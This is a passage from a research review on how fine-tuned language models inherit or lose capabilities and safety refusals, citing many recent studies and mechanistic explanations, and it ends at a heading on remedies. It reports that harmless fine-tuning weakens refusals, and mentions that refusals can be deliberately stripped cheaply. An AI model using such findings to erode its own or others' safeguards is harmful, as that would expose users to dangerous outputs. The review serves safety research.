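| Competition math (AIME 2024) | 13.0% | 52.0% | 55.7% |
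| Programming | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| Following instructions | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
| Questions about a conversation | 10.0% | 1.7% | 28.2% |

One possible explanation is that reinforcement learning preserves more of the network's internal mechanisms. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) identified the attention heads (components that move information between words) that a 3-billion-weight Qwen model used to answer chemistry questions. After two passes of training, the model fine-tuned with supervised learning still used 59.0% of those heads, while the model fine-tuned with reinforcement learning still used 72.5%.

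This is weak evidence about reinforcement learning alone, because it comes from one small model and the reinforcement-learning run started from the supervised child. The reinforcement-learning child also had the larger KL divergence from the original. Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured that divergence on older tasks, so it doesn't necessarily contradict Shenfeld and colleagues' rule in *RL's Razor*, which concerns divergence on the new task.

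Joshi and colleagues object, more seriously, that some comparisons used poor settings for supervised training. They reran the case where Chen and colleagues had seen supervised training cause the most forgetting, which was training Llama-3.1-8B on general knowledge. With different settings, supervised training matched reinforcement learning on the new task and caused essentially no loss of older abilities.

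Poor tuning seems less likely to explain the results in *RL's Razor*, which compared the best of many settings, and Joshi and colleagues did not repeat that paper's math experiment. They also found an advantage on the bar exam for learning from the model's own answers. A method that does so without reinforcement learning gained 26.7 points and lost 5.4 to forgetting, a better trade-off than ordinary supervised training. Overall, learning from a model's own answers seems to make it easier to limit forgetting, but supervised training can match it on some tasks.

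Reinforcement learning can also cause forgetting within a single training run. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026), a model kept learning to solve new math problems while losing its ability to solve others, and replay greatly reduced this forgetting.

### Hidden and erased abilities

A model that fails a test may still have the ability being tested. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) trained a model on one task and then another. Accuracy on the first task fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps of training on the second. The experimenters could restore it to nearly 100% at that point, and to 96% at the end of training on the second task.

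Palit and colleagues taught a language model facts about two groups of fictional people, then trained it on facts about new people, with answers resembling those for the second group. Recall of the first group collapsed, then partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, even though this training included none of the old material. Recall then slowly declined.

Their explanation follows from the equation above. Early in training, the new facts push all the internal states in the same direction, which favors the new answers and hides the old ones. The old facts keep their positions relative to one another, so the model can recall them again when this shared shift shrinks. Changes specific to each fact build up more slowly and cause lasting loss. In a pretrained language model, removing one direction from each weight update restored recall of old facts.

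A better prompt is enough to reveal some abilities that fine-tuning has hidden. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) found that models specialized in code might answer a question about a US president and then add program code, which made the answer hard to extract. Showing the model a few examples of the expected format reduced the problem.

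Researchers studying inheritance should therefore retest apparent losses, first with examples in the prompt and then after brief retraining on a small amount of the earlier training material. They should give the same retraining to a model that never had the ability, so they can tell recovery from new learning. The difference could matter for later generations, because an ability hidden in one model might reappear in a model derived from it.

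### Why released models look better than average

Harmon and colleagues compared almost 30 widely used models with the versions they came from and found mostly low to moderate forgetting, far less than many laboratory studies had reported. Better training methods may explain some of this difference. Selection may also contribute, because developers usually train several versions and release one that scores well in tests.

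Suppose a fine-tuning update lowers a benchmark score by 5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If a developer makes ten versions and releases the best, the released model will score about 2.7 points above its parent on average. Someone who saw only released models would conclude that fine-tuning improves the ability, even though a typical update reduces it. Selection also flattens the parent–offspring slope if developers release only children that score above some threshold, because a weak parent's children then appear in the data only when they score unusually well.

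Models in public collections vary widely in quality. *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories* (Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen, 2026) tested more than 2,000 uploaded models from four families on a mix of knowledge, common sense, math and code.

| Family | Best official model | Average tested model | Best tested model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 71.6% | 58.8% | 73.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.3% | 59.9% | 79.1% |
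| Mistral-7B | 55.6% | 43.1% | 69.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.3% | 60.1% | 74.7% |

The average model was 11 to 18 points worse than the best official one, although the best uploads beat it in every family. These gaps don't measure forgetting alone, because some uploads probably descend from a weaker official version, and strict limits on answer length may have hurt models that reason at length. But Kahana and colleagues deliberately included the most popular models and had to leave out those that wouldn't run, so a typical upload may be even worse.

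Four families are too few to estimate heritability. Regressing the average tested model on the best official one gives a slope of 0.8, but excluding Mistral lowers it to 0.06.

**Selection protects only the abilities that developers check.** Tang and colleagues tested 16 popular models from Hugging Face, half specialized in math and half in code. The math models' average score on a competition exam rose from 11.3% to 56.0%, while their score for following instructions fell from 71.3% to 52.7%. The code models' average score rose from 20.1% to 55.5% on programming but fell from 95.9% to 62.2% on questions about a conversation. Selecting models for capability won't protect refusals either if developers don't test them.

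### Which capabilities last

The broadest comparison of abilities in recent models is *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026). It covers seven instruction-following Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 4 to 80 billion parameters. Thede and colleagues trained them further on general examples mixed with specialist ones from either law or medicine. The table shows how supervised training on the legal mixture changed scores relative to each original model, averaged over model sizes.

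| Ability | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, basic math and code | −4.3% | −11.3% | Stable |
| Harder reasoning | −8.2% | Clear loss | Largely stable |
| Following instructions | −13.5% | −2.9% | −2.1% |
| Using long documents | Stable | Minor loss | Stable |
| Working in other languages | −29.4% | Largely stable | Clear loss |

A fine-tuned model can do well on the usual tests and still get much worse at other tasks. After legal training, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.4% higher on general knowledge and 0.7% higher on following instructions, but 16.4% lower on tests in other languages. Larger models were not consistently less prone to such losses.

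The training method mattered more. In one controlled comparison, supervised training reduced scores by 12.7% on average, while direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favor the better of two answers, reduced them by only 2.7%. More general training data brought no consistent benefit, and lower-rank adapters reduced forgetting only with some loss of legal skill. Thede and colleagues used the same training settings for every model, so some of the difference between model families may come from how well those settings suited each one.

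Average scores can also hide losses of particular facts. Harmon and colleagues counted questions that a model had answered correctly before training and got wrong afterward, and subtracted the number expected from lucky guesses. For a test with k options, the expected share is

[(1 − accuracy before)/(k − 1)] × (1 − accuracy after).

If a model scores 70% on a four-option test both before and after training, guessing alone would turn 3% of the answers from right to wrong. Beyond what guessing would explain, the largest losses tended to be in knowledge and culture, while math and logic often improved.

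Measured capability loss also depends on the form of the test. Joshi and colleagues found that multiple-choice scores for knowledge and common sense stayed fairly stable even when supervised training damaged abilities that require a written answer, such as coding, math and following instructions. Some of this damage is probably to how the models format their answers. The math models that Tang and colleagues tested fell from 90.6% to 50.2% on school math in several languages, but the scoring required a particular phrase before the answer.

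Multiple-choice knowledge and common sense survive fine-tuning fairly well. The ability to use long documents does too, although the evidence for this ability comes mainly from *CapTrack*. Math and coding usually survive or improve when the new training uses those skills, but can decline when it doesn't. Instruction following and the ability to work in other languages are the least reliably retained, especially after supervised training on narrow data. Developers can expect the best retention when they use moderate training settings, either replay older training material or let the model learn from its own answers, and test older skills before choosing which version to release.

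## Loss of refusals and harm avoidance after fine-tuning

Developers can unintentionally weaken a chat model's refusals by fine-tuning it on harmless data, as Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo on harmless instructions, then gave them 330 prohibited requests in 11 categories. After GPT-3.5 Turbo was fine-tuned with one pass through the Alpaca dataset, a GPT-4 judge gave its answers to 31.8% of the requests the worst score on a five-point harmfulness scale.

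It is less clear how much of that came from fine-tuning. The original model's rate was 1.8% in another of the paper's experiments, but that experiment used a different system prompt. In Lyu and colleagues' tests, changing only the prompt moved GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate by more than 26 points. Qi and colleagues' charts, which give each dataset its own starting point, still show harmfulness rising after fine-tuning, so there was a loss, though 30 points may overstate it.

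### Accidental and deliberate loss

Qi and colleagues also removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals on purpose, for less than 20 cents. Deliberate removal reveals little about inheritance because the developer is training against the trait, whereas accidental loss shows how well refusals survive training for other purposes.

Averaging accidental and deliberate losses together can be misleading. Suppose 90 of 100 derivatives each lose 5 points of refusal by accident, and developers strip 90 points from each of the other ten. The average loss is 13.5 points, which describes neither group. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) started from about 2,700 public derivatives of four small models and kept two lineages, of nine and five models, for testing. It deliberately included models that developers had trained on harmful data or stripped of refusals, so the average loss across its test models would not estimate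 accidental loss.

### Instructions weaken refusals more than exam questions do

Newer models still lose refusals by accident, but only with some kinds of data. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned eight chat models on five harmless datasets, with three random seeds for each combination. Alpaca, Dolly (a general set from Databricks) and Code-Alpaca (programming) contain instructions and answers. GSM8K contains school math problems, and MedQA contains medical exam questions. Each run trained a low-rank adapter on 1,600 examples. The table shows the share of 288 harmful requests that each parent complied with, and the average for its children.

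| Parent | Parent complies | Children, instruction data | Children, math and medical data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 43.7% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 27.4% | 2.8% |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 65.9% | 24.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3% | 16.4% | 4.0% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1.0% | 23.4% | 14.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.4% | 18.8% | 1.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.7% | 17.9% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 17.1% | 0.6% |

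All 72 children trained on instructions complied more often than their parents, by 24 points on average. Of the 48 children trained on math or medical questions, 29 complied less often than their parents, usually by less than three points. The one clear exception was OLMo-2-13B, whose three math children complied with 24 to 36% of the requests. The programming instructions weakened refusals in most of the models, so training on a technical subject doesn't preserve refusals by itself.

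The loss also came early. In the first-seed runs that ended with clearly weaker refusals, harmful compliance had risen by a median of 9 points after 200 training examples, 18 points after 400, and 22 points by the end.

Results from other experiments conflict on whether math training weakens safety. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that adapter training on GSM8K substantially weakened the safety of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Cao and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.3% of harmful requests after math training, slightly less than before. They used only part of the GSM8K data, so longer training in *RefusalGuard* might explain the difference, but that is a guess.

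### Five near-identical training runs

Fine-tuning the same parent on the same data can produce children with quite different refusal rates. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, by Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues at the National Research Council of Canada, measures this variation. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 separately on Dolly and on an equally large sample of Alpaca, 14,624 examples each, after removing safety-related questions from both. For each combination of model and dataset, they made five runs that differed only in the random seed, and saved a version after each of five passes through the data. They gave every version the 440 dangerous requests in SORRY-Bench, and a judge model decided whether each answer gave substantial help.

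Harmfulness rose substantially in all four combinations, and further passes either raised it more or left it at the higher level. The paper presents the parents' scores only in a chart, so retention can't be calculated precisely. Scores varied most among Llama children after four passes through Dolly, from 0.73 to 0.82. The tests allowed some randomness in the answers, so even the same fine-tuned model could refuse a request on one attempt and comply on the next.

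The paper calls both parent models instruction-tuned, but its links lead to the versions that Meta and Mistral released without instruction tuning. If the experiments used those versions, part of the rise may come from the models learning to follow instructions rather than from a loss of refusals.

Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned the Llama model on its own answers to the Dolly and Alpaca questions instead of the original ones. Its harmfulness rose far less, and after one pass through its own Dolly answers it was safer than before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning by itself therefore can't account for most of the rise seen with the original answers. This control doesn't show which parent versions they used, because a model's own answers would also teach it little about following instructions.

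A refusal rate doesn't measure how offensive the compliant answers are, so Fraser and colleagues examined that too. They took requests for hate speech that the models had not refused and scored the replies with Perspective API, a Google tool that estimates the probability that a reader would find a text toxic. Fine-tuning Mistral on Dolly raised both the average and the maximum toxicity. The Llama model's average changed much less, although it complied more often. When a user asked for insults to use on a relative at dinner, both fine-tuned models' replies counted as compliance, but the Llama model's was an innocuous remark about the economy that scored 0.04, and the Mistral model's was a list of slurs that scored 0.90.

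By contrast, when Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, the resulting models complied with fewer dangerous requests than the parent model. OpenAI runs a safety evaluation on each new model and may add other protections, so this result is weak evidence of what fine-tuning alone does. It does show that a provider can deliver fine-tuned models that refuse more than their parent. However, some of the fine-tuned models' answers were more toxic than the parent's, including a death threat.

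Cao and colleagues' results suggest that seed-to-seed variation is usually moderate but occasionally very large. Three children of Qwen3-14B trained on Code-Alpaca complied with 10%, 13% and 36% of the harmful requests. Across all the instruction-trained children, the standard deviation between seeds was about 6 points. A single run is therefore enough to distinguish a 25-point loss from none, but not to rank two parents whose children differ by 10 points, because the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 8.5 points.

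### Children as safe as their parents

The best evidence against a general loss comes from Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency vs. Alignment*. They fine-tuned four models with 7 or 8 billion weights on two popular conversation datasets and analyzed 235 fine-tuned versions. The average safety score fell by only 2.58 points from the original models' 81.3 out of 100, so the fine-tuned versions kept about 97% of the original score. The drop was not statistically significant.

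The average is small partly because opposite effects cancel out. Taraghi and colleagues used four methods that train few or no weights. Low-rank adapters and IA³, which rescales some of the model's internal signals, often preserved or improved safety. Prompt tuning and P-tuning, which leave the model's weights unchanged and train artificial words placed before the user's message, more often reduced it. The results also varied by parent model. Llama's safety changed little, Qwen's improved slightly, Mistral's varied widely, and only Gemma's declined significantly.

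This is hard to reconcile with Cao and colleagues' results, since both studies trained low-rank adapters on general instructions. A low learning rate is probably not the whole explanation, because some of Taraghi and colleagues' runs used a rate five times higher than Cao and colleagues' and showed no consistent extra loss of safety. However, the analysis excluded runs that failed outright, most of which had high learning rates, as well as 19 children that could no longer hold a conversation. The training text may also matter. ChatGPT wrote the answers in one of the conversation datasets, and models trained on them may have learned its caution. When Taraghi and colleagues trained 96 further models on programming instructions, safety did fall significantly, but not significantly more than in matched conversation runs.

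Results are only partly consistent on which kinds of refusal are most fragile. Qi and colleagues found malware and fraud among the categories most vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmless data. Using the same 330 requests, Taraghi and colleagues found that refusal declined steeply for fraud but improved for malware.

**The number of passes through the data has no consistent effect.** In Fraser and colleagues' experiments, harmfulness stayed level or rose with more passes, but in Vishnubhotla and colleagues' it mostly fell back, leaving two 8B models about as safe as their parents. Qi and colleagues found that extra passes didn't necessarily increase harmfulness, possibly because overfitting also makes models worse at producing harmful answers. Taraghi and colleagues found little difference between one pass and five.

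### Fine-tuned models that developers have published

Released models are a better guide to what users encounter. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) compared 14 published medical models with their general-purpose counterparts. Each model was asked to control a simulated hospital robot and given 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm. A judge then checked the resulting actions against the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics.

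Seven of the 14 medical models violated the principles less often than their counterparts. On average, the medical models' violation rate was 3.4 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.45). The UltraMedical models were safer than their counterparts, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models were less safe. Google's MedGemma was less safe at 4 billion weights but safer at 27 billion.

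These results are only moderately reassuring that derivative models inherit safety traits. Many of the general models had little safety to lose on this test, since the 17 Llama models in the study violated the principles in 80.7% of cases on average. Also, the counterpart may not be the exact version a developer started from.

*JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test built from medical conversations in Japanese, found a clear decline in another family. II-Medical-8B scored 4.50 for safety, 80% of the 5.60 scored by its parent, Qwen3-8B. The 32B version scored 4.85, 76% of its parent's 6.40. So the safety of published models doesn't always change in the same direction, and medical training in itself doesn't determine whether a derivative model becomes less safe.

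### An average, but not yet a slope

Most of these experiments can estimate only an average loss. Fraser and colleagues used two open parents and Taraghi and colleagues used four, which is too few to estimate a useful parent–offspring slope. Nakao and Takemoto had 14 pairs, which could support a rough slope, but they report the average difference instead, and several of their medical models share a general-purpose relative.

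Cao and colleagues' data come closest to showing whether safer parents have safer children, but the result depends on one parent. Regressing the average harmful compliance of the instruction-trained children on that of the eight parents gives a slope of 1.7. Without Ministral-8B, the slope is −1.5, with a standard error of 1.7. The other seven parents differ too little in harmful compliance to show whether the slope is positive or negative.

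The sibling correlation, which doesn't use the parents' own scores, is much more informative. It is 0.84, 0.91 and 0.93 for children trained on Dolly, Alpaca and Code-Alpaca, respectively. Excluding Ministral-8B lowers it to between 0.71 and 0.77. Most of the variation among children trained on the same data is therefore associated with which parent they came from, even though the parents' refusal rates are similar. For example, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B both complied with 0.7% of the requests, but their instruction-trained children complied with 44% and 18%, respectively.

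Taraghi and colleagues' results show the same thing on a smaller scale. Their Llama and Gemma parents had similar safety scores, 93.9 and 92.1, but only the scores of Gemma's children fell significantly. A child also seems to inherit how well its refusals withstand training, which an ordinary refusal test of the parent doesn't measure. A developer choosing between two parents would probably learn more from fine-tuning a few trial children of each than from comparing the parents' refusal rates.

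The correlations warrant caution because four of the eight parents belong to the Qwen3 family and so aren't fully independent. Cao and colleagues also used the same adapter settings for every parent, and those settings may have been harsher on some models than others.

### Refusals and capabilities side by side

Few studies measure a safeguard and a capability in comparable ways. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the starkest contrast between the two. After training on only 100 harmless examples, models that had refused almost every harmful request complied with as many as 85.7% of them, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. The table compares this result with two studies from earlier sections. The safety column shows the share of answers that were not harmful, as a percentage of the parent's share.

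| Study | Safety kept | Capability kept | Capability tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, worst case | 14% | About 90% | Science questions |
| Lyu and colleagues, Llama 2 with the plain template | 92% | 165% | School math, the training task |
| Vishnubhotla and colleagues, Llama-3.2-1B | 99% | About 360% | Multiple-choice science, the training task |

In each row, the model kept more of its capability than of its safety, but none of these comparisons is quite fair. Guo and colleagues' 14% is their worst result, and they used separate models for the two measurements, one trained to refuse and the other on a knowledge task. In the other two studies, the developers were training the capability that was measured, so improvement was to be expected. Much of the 360% probably comes from the model learning the expected answer format.

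A fairer test would compare refusals with skills that the new training didn't target. Cao and colleagues' eight parent models did not comply with 94.9% of harmful requests on average. After instruction training, that share fell to 71.2%, so the fine-tuned models kept 75% of the original rate. The Llama models that Thede and colleagues trained on legal text kept about 96% of their performance on knowledge, basic math and code, and 87% on following instructions, but only 71% on tasks in other languages. By this rough comparison, refusals survive fine-tuning less well than most capabilities, though about as well as the most fragile ones. This ranking is tentative because the two studies used different models and training data.

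Taraghi and colleagues measured safety and conversational quality in the same derivative models and found that changes in the two were positively correlated, so training runs that damaged one tended to damage the other. The correlation was weaker or even negative for the adapter methods, especially IA³. By contrast, Qi and colleagues report that their fine-tuned models remained capable at ordinary tasks, and that some models without their original safeguards even did slightly better.

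### Which models lose most

Larger models don't reliably lose less safety when fine-tuned. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on instruction data raised harmful compliance by 24 points in Qwen3-8B, 17 in Qwen3-14B and 15 in Qwen3-32B. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024) also found that smaller Qwen2.5 models lost more safety than larger ones, but that larger Gemma-2 models lost more than smaller ones. The larger II-Medical model also lost more safety than the smaller one.

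In the one direct comparison, full fine-tuning weakened refusals more than training adapters did. When Cao and colleagues trained all the weights on the three instruction datasets, the average harmful compliance of Llama-3.1-8B's derivatives rose to 76%, compared with 44% for adapters. For Qwen3-8B's derivatives, it was 52%, compared with 27%.

For recent open chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights, a reasonable estimate is that briefly training an adapter on general or programming instructions raises harmful compliance by 15 to 25 points. The increase can exceed 40 points if the parent model is vulnerable, but it can also be close to zero, as Taraghi and colleagues found. Training on narrow question-and-answer data usually adds little or nothing. These figures come from tests that used plainly worded requests, modest amounts of training, and no hosted model newer than GPT-4o-mini, so the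 figures can't be extended to today's most capable systems.

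## Why refusals are overwritten and what makes them last

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals. The explanations make different predictions and point to different remedies.

| Explanation | What fine-tuning does | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Stock phrases | Overwrites a few memorized sentences | Varied, specific refusals last longer |
| Early tokens | Changes how answers begin | Supplying the first words of a refusal restores safety |
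| Few weights | Disturbs a small, sensitive part of the network | Avoiding that part preserves refusals |
| Curvature | Gradually turns harmless updates toward sensitive directions | Damage starts slowly and then accelerates |
| Routing | Breaks the link between recognizing harm and refusing | A few examples restore refusals |
| Pull toward pretraining | Returns the model to habits learned from far more data | Larger models lose refusals faster |

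More than one of these could be right, because some concern what the model learned and others concern how training changes its weights.

### Refusals as stock phrases

Zhang and colleagues, in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, argue that models easily stop refusing because they learned refusal as a narrow habit. They gave 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful instructions to two chat models and compared the first five words of the answers. The most common opening accounted for about 1% of answers to harmless instructions but more than 20% of answers to harmful ones. Half of Llama-3-8B's answers to harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information".

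They then trained a model to answer harmful requests with a fixed refusal, a fixed sentence on an unrelated subject, or a natural response written for each request. Within about 100 steps, the model reproduced either fixed sentence almost perfectly, even for harmful requests it had not seen in training, but it never matched the natural responses word for word. It therefore learned the fixed refusal much as it learned the unrelated sentence. Any constant answer is easy to learn, however, and this test doesn't show that constant answers are also easily overwritten.

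Zhang and colleagues next measured how strongly each kind of answer pushes on the model's weights. They used the same four harmful prompts for each kind and computed the gradient for the output layer without updating the model. The gradient norm is the size of the push. The last column shows how closely the gradient's direction matches that of the fixed refusal, where 1 is identical and 0 is unrelated.

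| Training answer | Error | Gradient norm | Match with fixed refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | 6.74 | 58.6 | 1.00 |
| Arbitrary fixed sentence | 7.09 | 54.4 | 0.30 |
| Fixed refusal with explanation | 4.30 | 26.2 | 0.23 |
| Natural response | 1.23 | 7.3 | −0.05 |

The fixed refusal pushes eight times as hard as the natural response, which suggests that natural responses are closer to what the model would already write. But this result comes from only one layer and four prompts, and the natural responses differ from the fixed ones in length, variety and how well they fit the request. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these influences.

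### Do natural refusals last longer?

To produce natural responses in bulk, Zhang and colleagues asked chat models to analyze why each request was harmful. Llama's chat model still began 94% of its responses with a conventional refusal, so the researchers first weakened its refusals by training it on 100 harmful examples and suppressing an internal signal linked to refusing. The share of conventional openings fell to 0.2%, and the average response grew from 36 to 117 words.

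They then trained three base models in two stages, first on 9,000 harmless instructions and 1,000 harmful ones paired with safe responses, then on 10,000 more harmless instructions. The table shows how often the models responded harmfully to a standard set of 520 dangerous requests before and after the second stage, with the increase in percentage points in brackets.

| Base model | Fixed refusals | Chat model's usual answers | Natural responses |
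|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3 → 74.8% (25.6) | 46.5 → 63.8% (17.3) | 28.8 → 58.7% (29.9) |
| Mistral-7B | 23.9 → 86.5% (62.6) | 18.3 → 73.2% (54.9) | 10.5 → 70.1% (59.6) |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.9 → 79.8% (38.0) | 37.7 → 68.7% (31.0) | 35.1 → 60.6% (25.5) |

Natural responses produced the least harmful model in every row, before and after the further training. The evidence that they also last longer is weaker. In Qwen2.5-7B, the harmful rate rose more with natural responses than with fixed refusals, both in percentage points and in log-odds (1.26 against 1.12). The model trained on natural responses kept a larger share of its harmless answers (58% against 50%), but that is because it started with more of them. In Mistral-7B, the harmful rate rose about equally with both, and Llama-3-8B was the only model where it rose clearly less with natural responses. In Qwen and Mistral, the rate rose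 by fewer points with the chat models' usual answers than with natural responses.

Preference optimization gave similarly mixed results. With natural responses, the final harmful rate was two to four points lower, but it had risen by more points in two of the three models.

A fairer test compares models that start out about equally safe. Zhang and colleagues trained two copies of a model on safe answers from the same pool, one on answers to which the model already assigned high probability and the other on answers to which it assigned low probability. Fine-tuning on harmless data then raised the first copy's rate of harmful responses from 14.8% to 58.6% and the second's from 12.9% to 65.8%. This supports the idea that safety training lasts longer when it uses familiar wording, but the advantage is small compared with the total loss of safety.

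Natural refusals had a larger advantage after math training. Llama-3-8B's refusal rate fell from 60.6% to 16.2% when it had learned fixed refusals, and from 67.7% to 34.2% when it had learned natural ones. This is a good reason for developers to use natural responses, though at best they slow the loss of refusals. Explaining a danger can also reveal something about it. Before any further training, the natural-response model gave highly specific harmful detail in reply to 5.2% of the dangerous requests, compared with 4.0% for the fixed-refusal model.

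Narrow training can make other skills fragile too. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) compared a model trained repeatedly on the same solutions to reasoning problems with one trained on them once. After further training with the same adapter, the first model had lost 9.2 points more accuracy than the second. When the experimenters instead merged the old adapter into the weights and trained a new one, the extra loss was only 0.2 points. This simple change is worth testing as a way to protect refusals too.

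### The first words of an answer

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that safety training mainly shapes the first few tokens of an answer. If so, fine-tuning that changes how answers begin could remove a refusal without affecting much else.

Guo and colleagues tested this by starting each answer with a fixed phrase such as "I'm sorry", without changing any weights. In a Llama model that had learned to refuse from 256 safety examples and then lost its refusals, the added phrase cut the rate of harmful answers from 85.7% to 34.9%. In one that had learned from 10,000 examples, the rate fell from 59.6% to 2.1%.

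Training models to refuse later in an answer has been less successful. Zhang and colleagues tried teaching Qwen2.5-7B to return to a fixed refusal after an unsafe beginning. Its rate of harmful responses was 64.8% before further training and 76.4% afterward, slightly worse than with ordinary fixed refusals. The rise was small mainly because the rate was already high.

### Sensitive weights and curved paths

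In an earlier pruning experiment, deleting a particular 3% of a model's weights destroyed its safety. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that this makes accidental loss of safety puzzling. If safety depends on d sensitive directions in a model with n weights, a random update puts only about d/n of its squared length into those directions. With 100 such directions and a billion weights, that is one part in ten million.

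Their answer is that training follows a curved path. Let θ* be the parent's weights, g the gradient of the new task's error, and H the matrix that describes how that gradient changes from place to place. After training for a short time t, the weights have moved by approximately

θ(t) − θ* ≈ −t·g + (t²/2)·H·g.

The first term may avoid the sensitive directions completely, but the second can still point into them. Movement in those directions then grows with t². The loss of safety grows with the square of that movement, and so with t⁴, which means that doubling the training time in this early phase makes the loss sixteen times as large.

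The proof requires that safety depend on a few steep directions, that the first update barely overlap with them, and that curvature turn later updates toward them. Springer and colleagues confirmed the first condition in models with 1.7 and 3 billion weights. They didn't measure the curvature because it would have taken too much computation. Instead, they used a simpler score of how much an update overlaps with the steep directions. This score separated most risky datasets from harmless ones in full fine-tuning, but it did not clearly track harmfulness when they trained adapters.

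Evidence is mixed on when models lose safety during training. Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 general instructions and measured how far its weights moved in the direction that training on harmful data would take them. While this drift was fast, early in training, the model's safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. It then fell below 1 even though the drift had slowed. That fits a slow start followed by a collapse, but in Cao and colleagues' experiments, most of the safety loss came early in training. The t⁴ law covers only the beginning of training, so it can't predict where the safety loss will level off.

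### A broken link between recognition and refusal

A model might still recognize a dangerous request after fine-tuning but no longer refuse it. Guo and colleagues call this a failure of routing. They estimated how strongly each layer of a Llama model leaned toward refusing or complying at the start of an answer. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the refusal signal still grew in the later layers, but the compliance signal appeared earlier and became stronger.

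Guo and colleagues then copied activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one. Copying the last layer's activations at the first position of the answer restored 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusing. A high figure is unsurprising here, because a model computes its next word directly from those activations. The weaker effect of copying earlier layers is more informative, because it suggests that the late layers determine whether the model refuses or complies.

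After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, training on ten safety examples brought the harmful rate back to 0%. After fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough. Some of this improvement could be new learning rather than recovery.

Other studies suggest that recognition of harmfulness survives. Cao and colleagues could still read harmfulness from fine-tuned models' activations after refusals had weakened. Zhang and colleagues could distinguish harmful from harmless prompts with about 99.7% accuracy in all their Llama models, but the prompts came from different datasets, so they may also have differed in style.

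The routing account predicts that capabilities will survive better than refusals, which is broadly what Guo and colleagues found. But their training also reduced the general-knowledge test score of the Llama model whose harmful rate reached 85.7%, from 66.5% to 52.5%.

Choosing harmless examples more carefully did not stop fine-tuning from overwriting refusals. Some researchers attribute the loss to examples whose gradients conflict with those of safety training. When Guo and colleagues fine-tuned models on the 100 examples with the least conflict, the models still gave harmful answers to 53 to 71% of dangerous requests.

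### A pull back toward pretraining

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang et al., 2024) attributes the loss of refusals to how much data the model was trained on for each behavior. In its analysis, further training worsens the model's fit to each earlier dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If the pretraining data were 1,000 times larger than the safety data, the fit to the safety data would worsen 1,000 times as much. The paper compares this to two springs joined end to end, in which the softer spring stretches more.

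This would explain why instruction following, which models also learn late and from relatively little data, is among the abilities that fine-tuning damages most. It does not explain as well why instruction datasets weaken refusals so much more than math or medical questions do. The derivation also assumes that the model learned all its data together, but real models train in stages.

Ji and colleagues report that the tendency to revert to pretrained behavior is stronger in larger models and after more pretraining. Yet in Cao and colleagues' experiments, the larger Qwen3 models lost less of their safety. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Ji and colleagues studied training meant to reverse alignment.

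The evidence best supports the view that fine-tuning changes whether a model acts on its recognition of harm, largely at the start of an answer. This would help explain Cao and colleagues' dataset results, since instruction data trains a model to comply with open-ended requests and exam questions do not. Curvature and the pull toward pretraining may explain why the change happens so easily, but the quantitative predictions of these explanations are poorly tested.

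### Does safety have directions of its own?

Many remedies assume that safety occupies a separate set of directions in the weights, which later training can avoid. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues tested this on five Llama and Qwen models in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025). They identified the main directions in which safety training had moved the weights, then fine-tuned the models on either math or harmful answers. Keeping only the part of each update that lay in those directions preserved more math skill and more harmfulness than keeping an equally large random part, so the directions seem to matter for learning in general.

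They also trained models on a mixture of 80% math and 20% harmful answers, then removed the supposed safety directions from the update. This made the models less harmful but also worse at math. In the standard aligned models, the harmful update overlapped more with the math update than with safety training.

*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) found more separation when developers added safety through a low-rank adapter. The similarity between the safety update and the model's main existing directions was usually below 0.1, compared with more than 0.4 after full fine-tuning. Safety may therefore be separable if developers train it this way. But these figures measure overlap with what the model already does, so a later update could still disturb the safety directions.

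### Remedies and who must apply them

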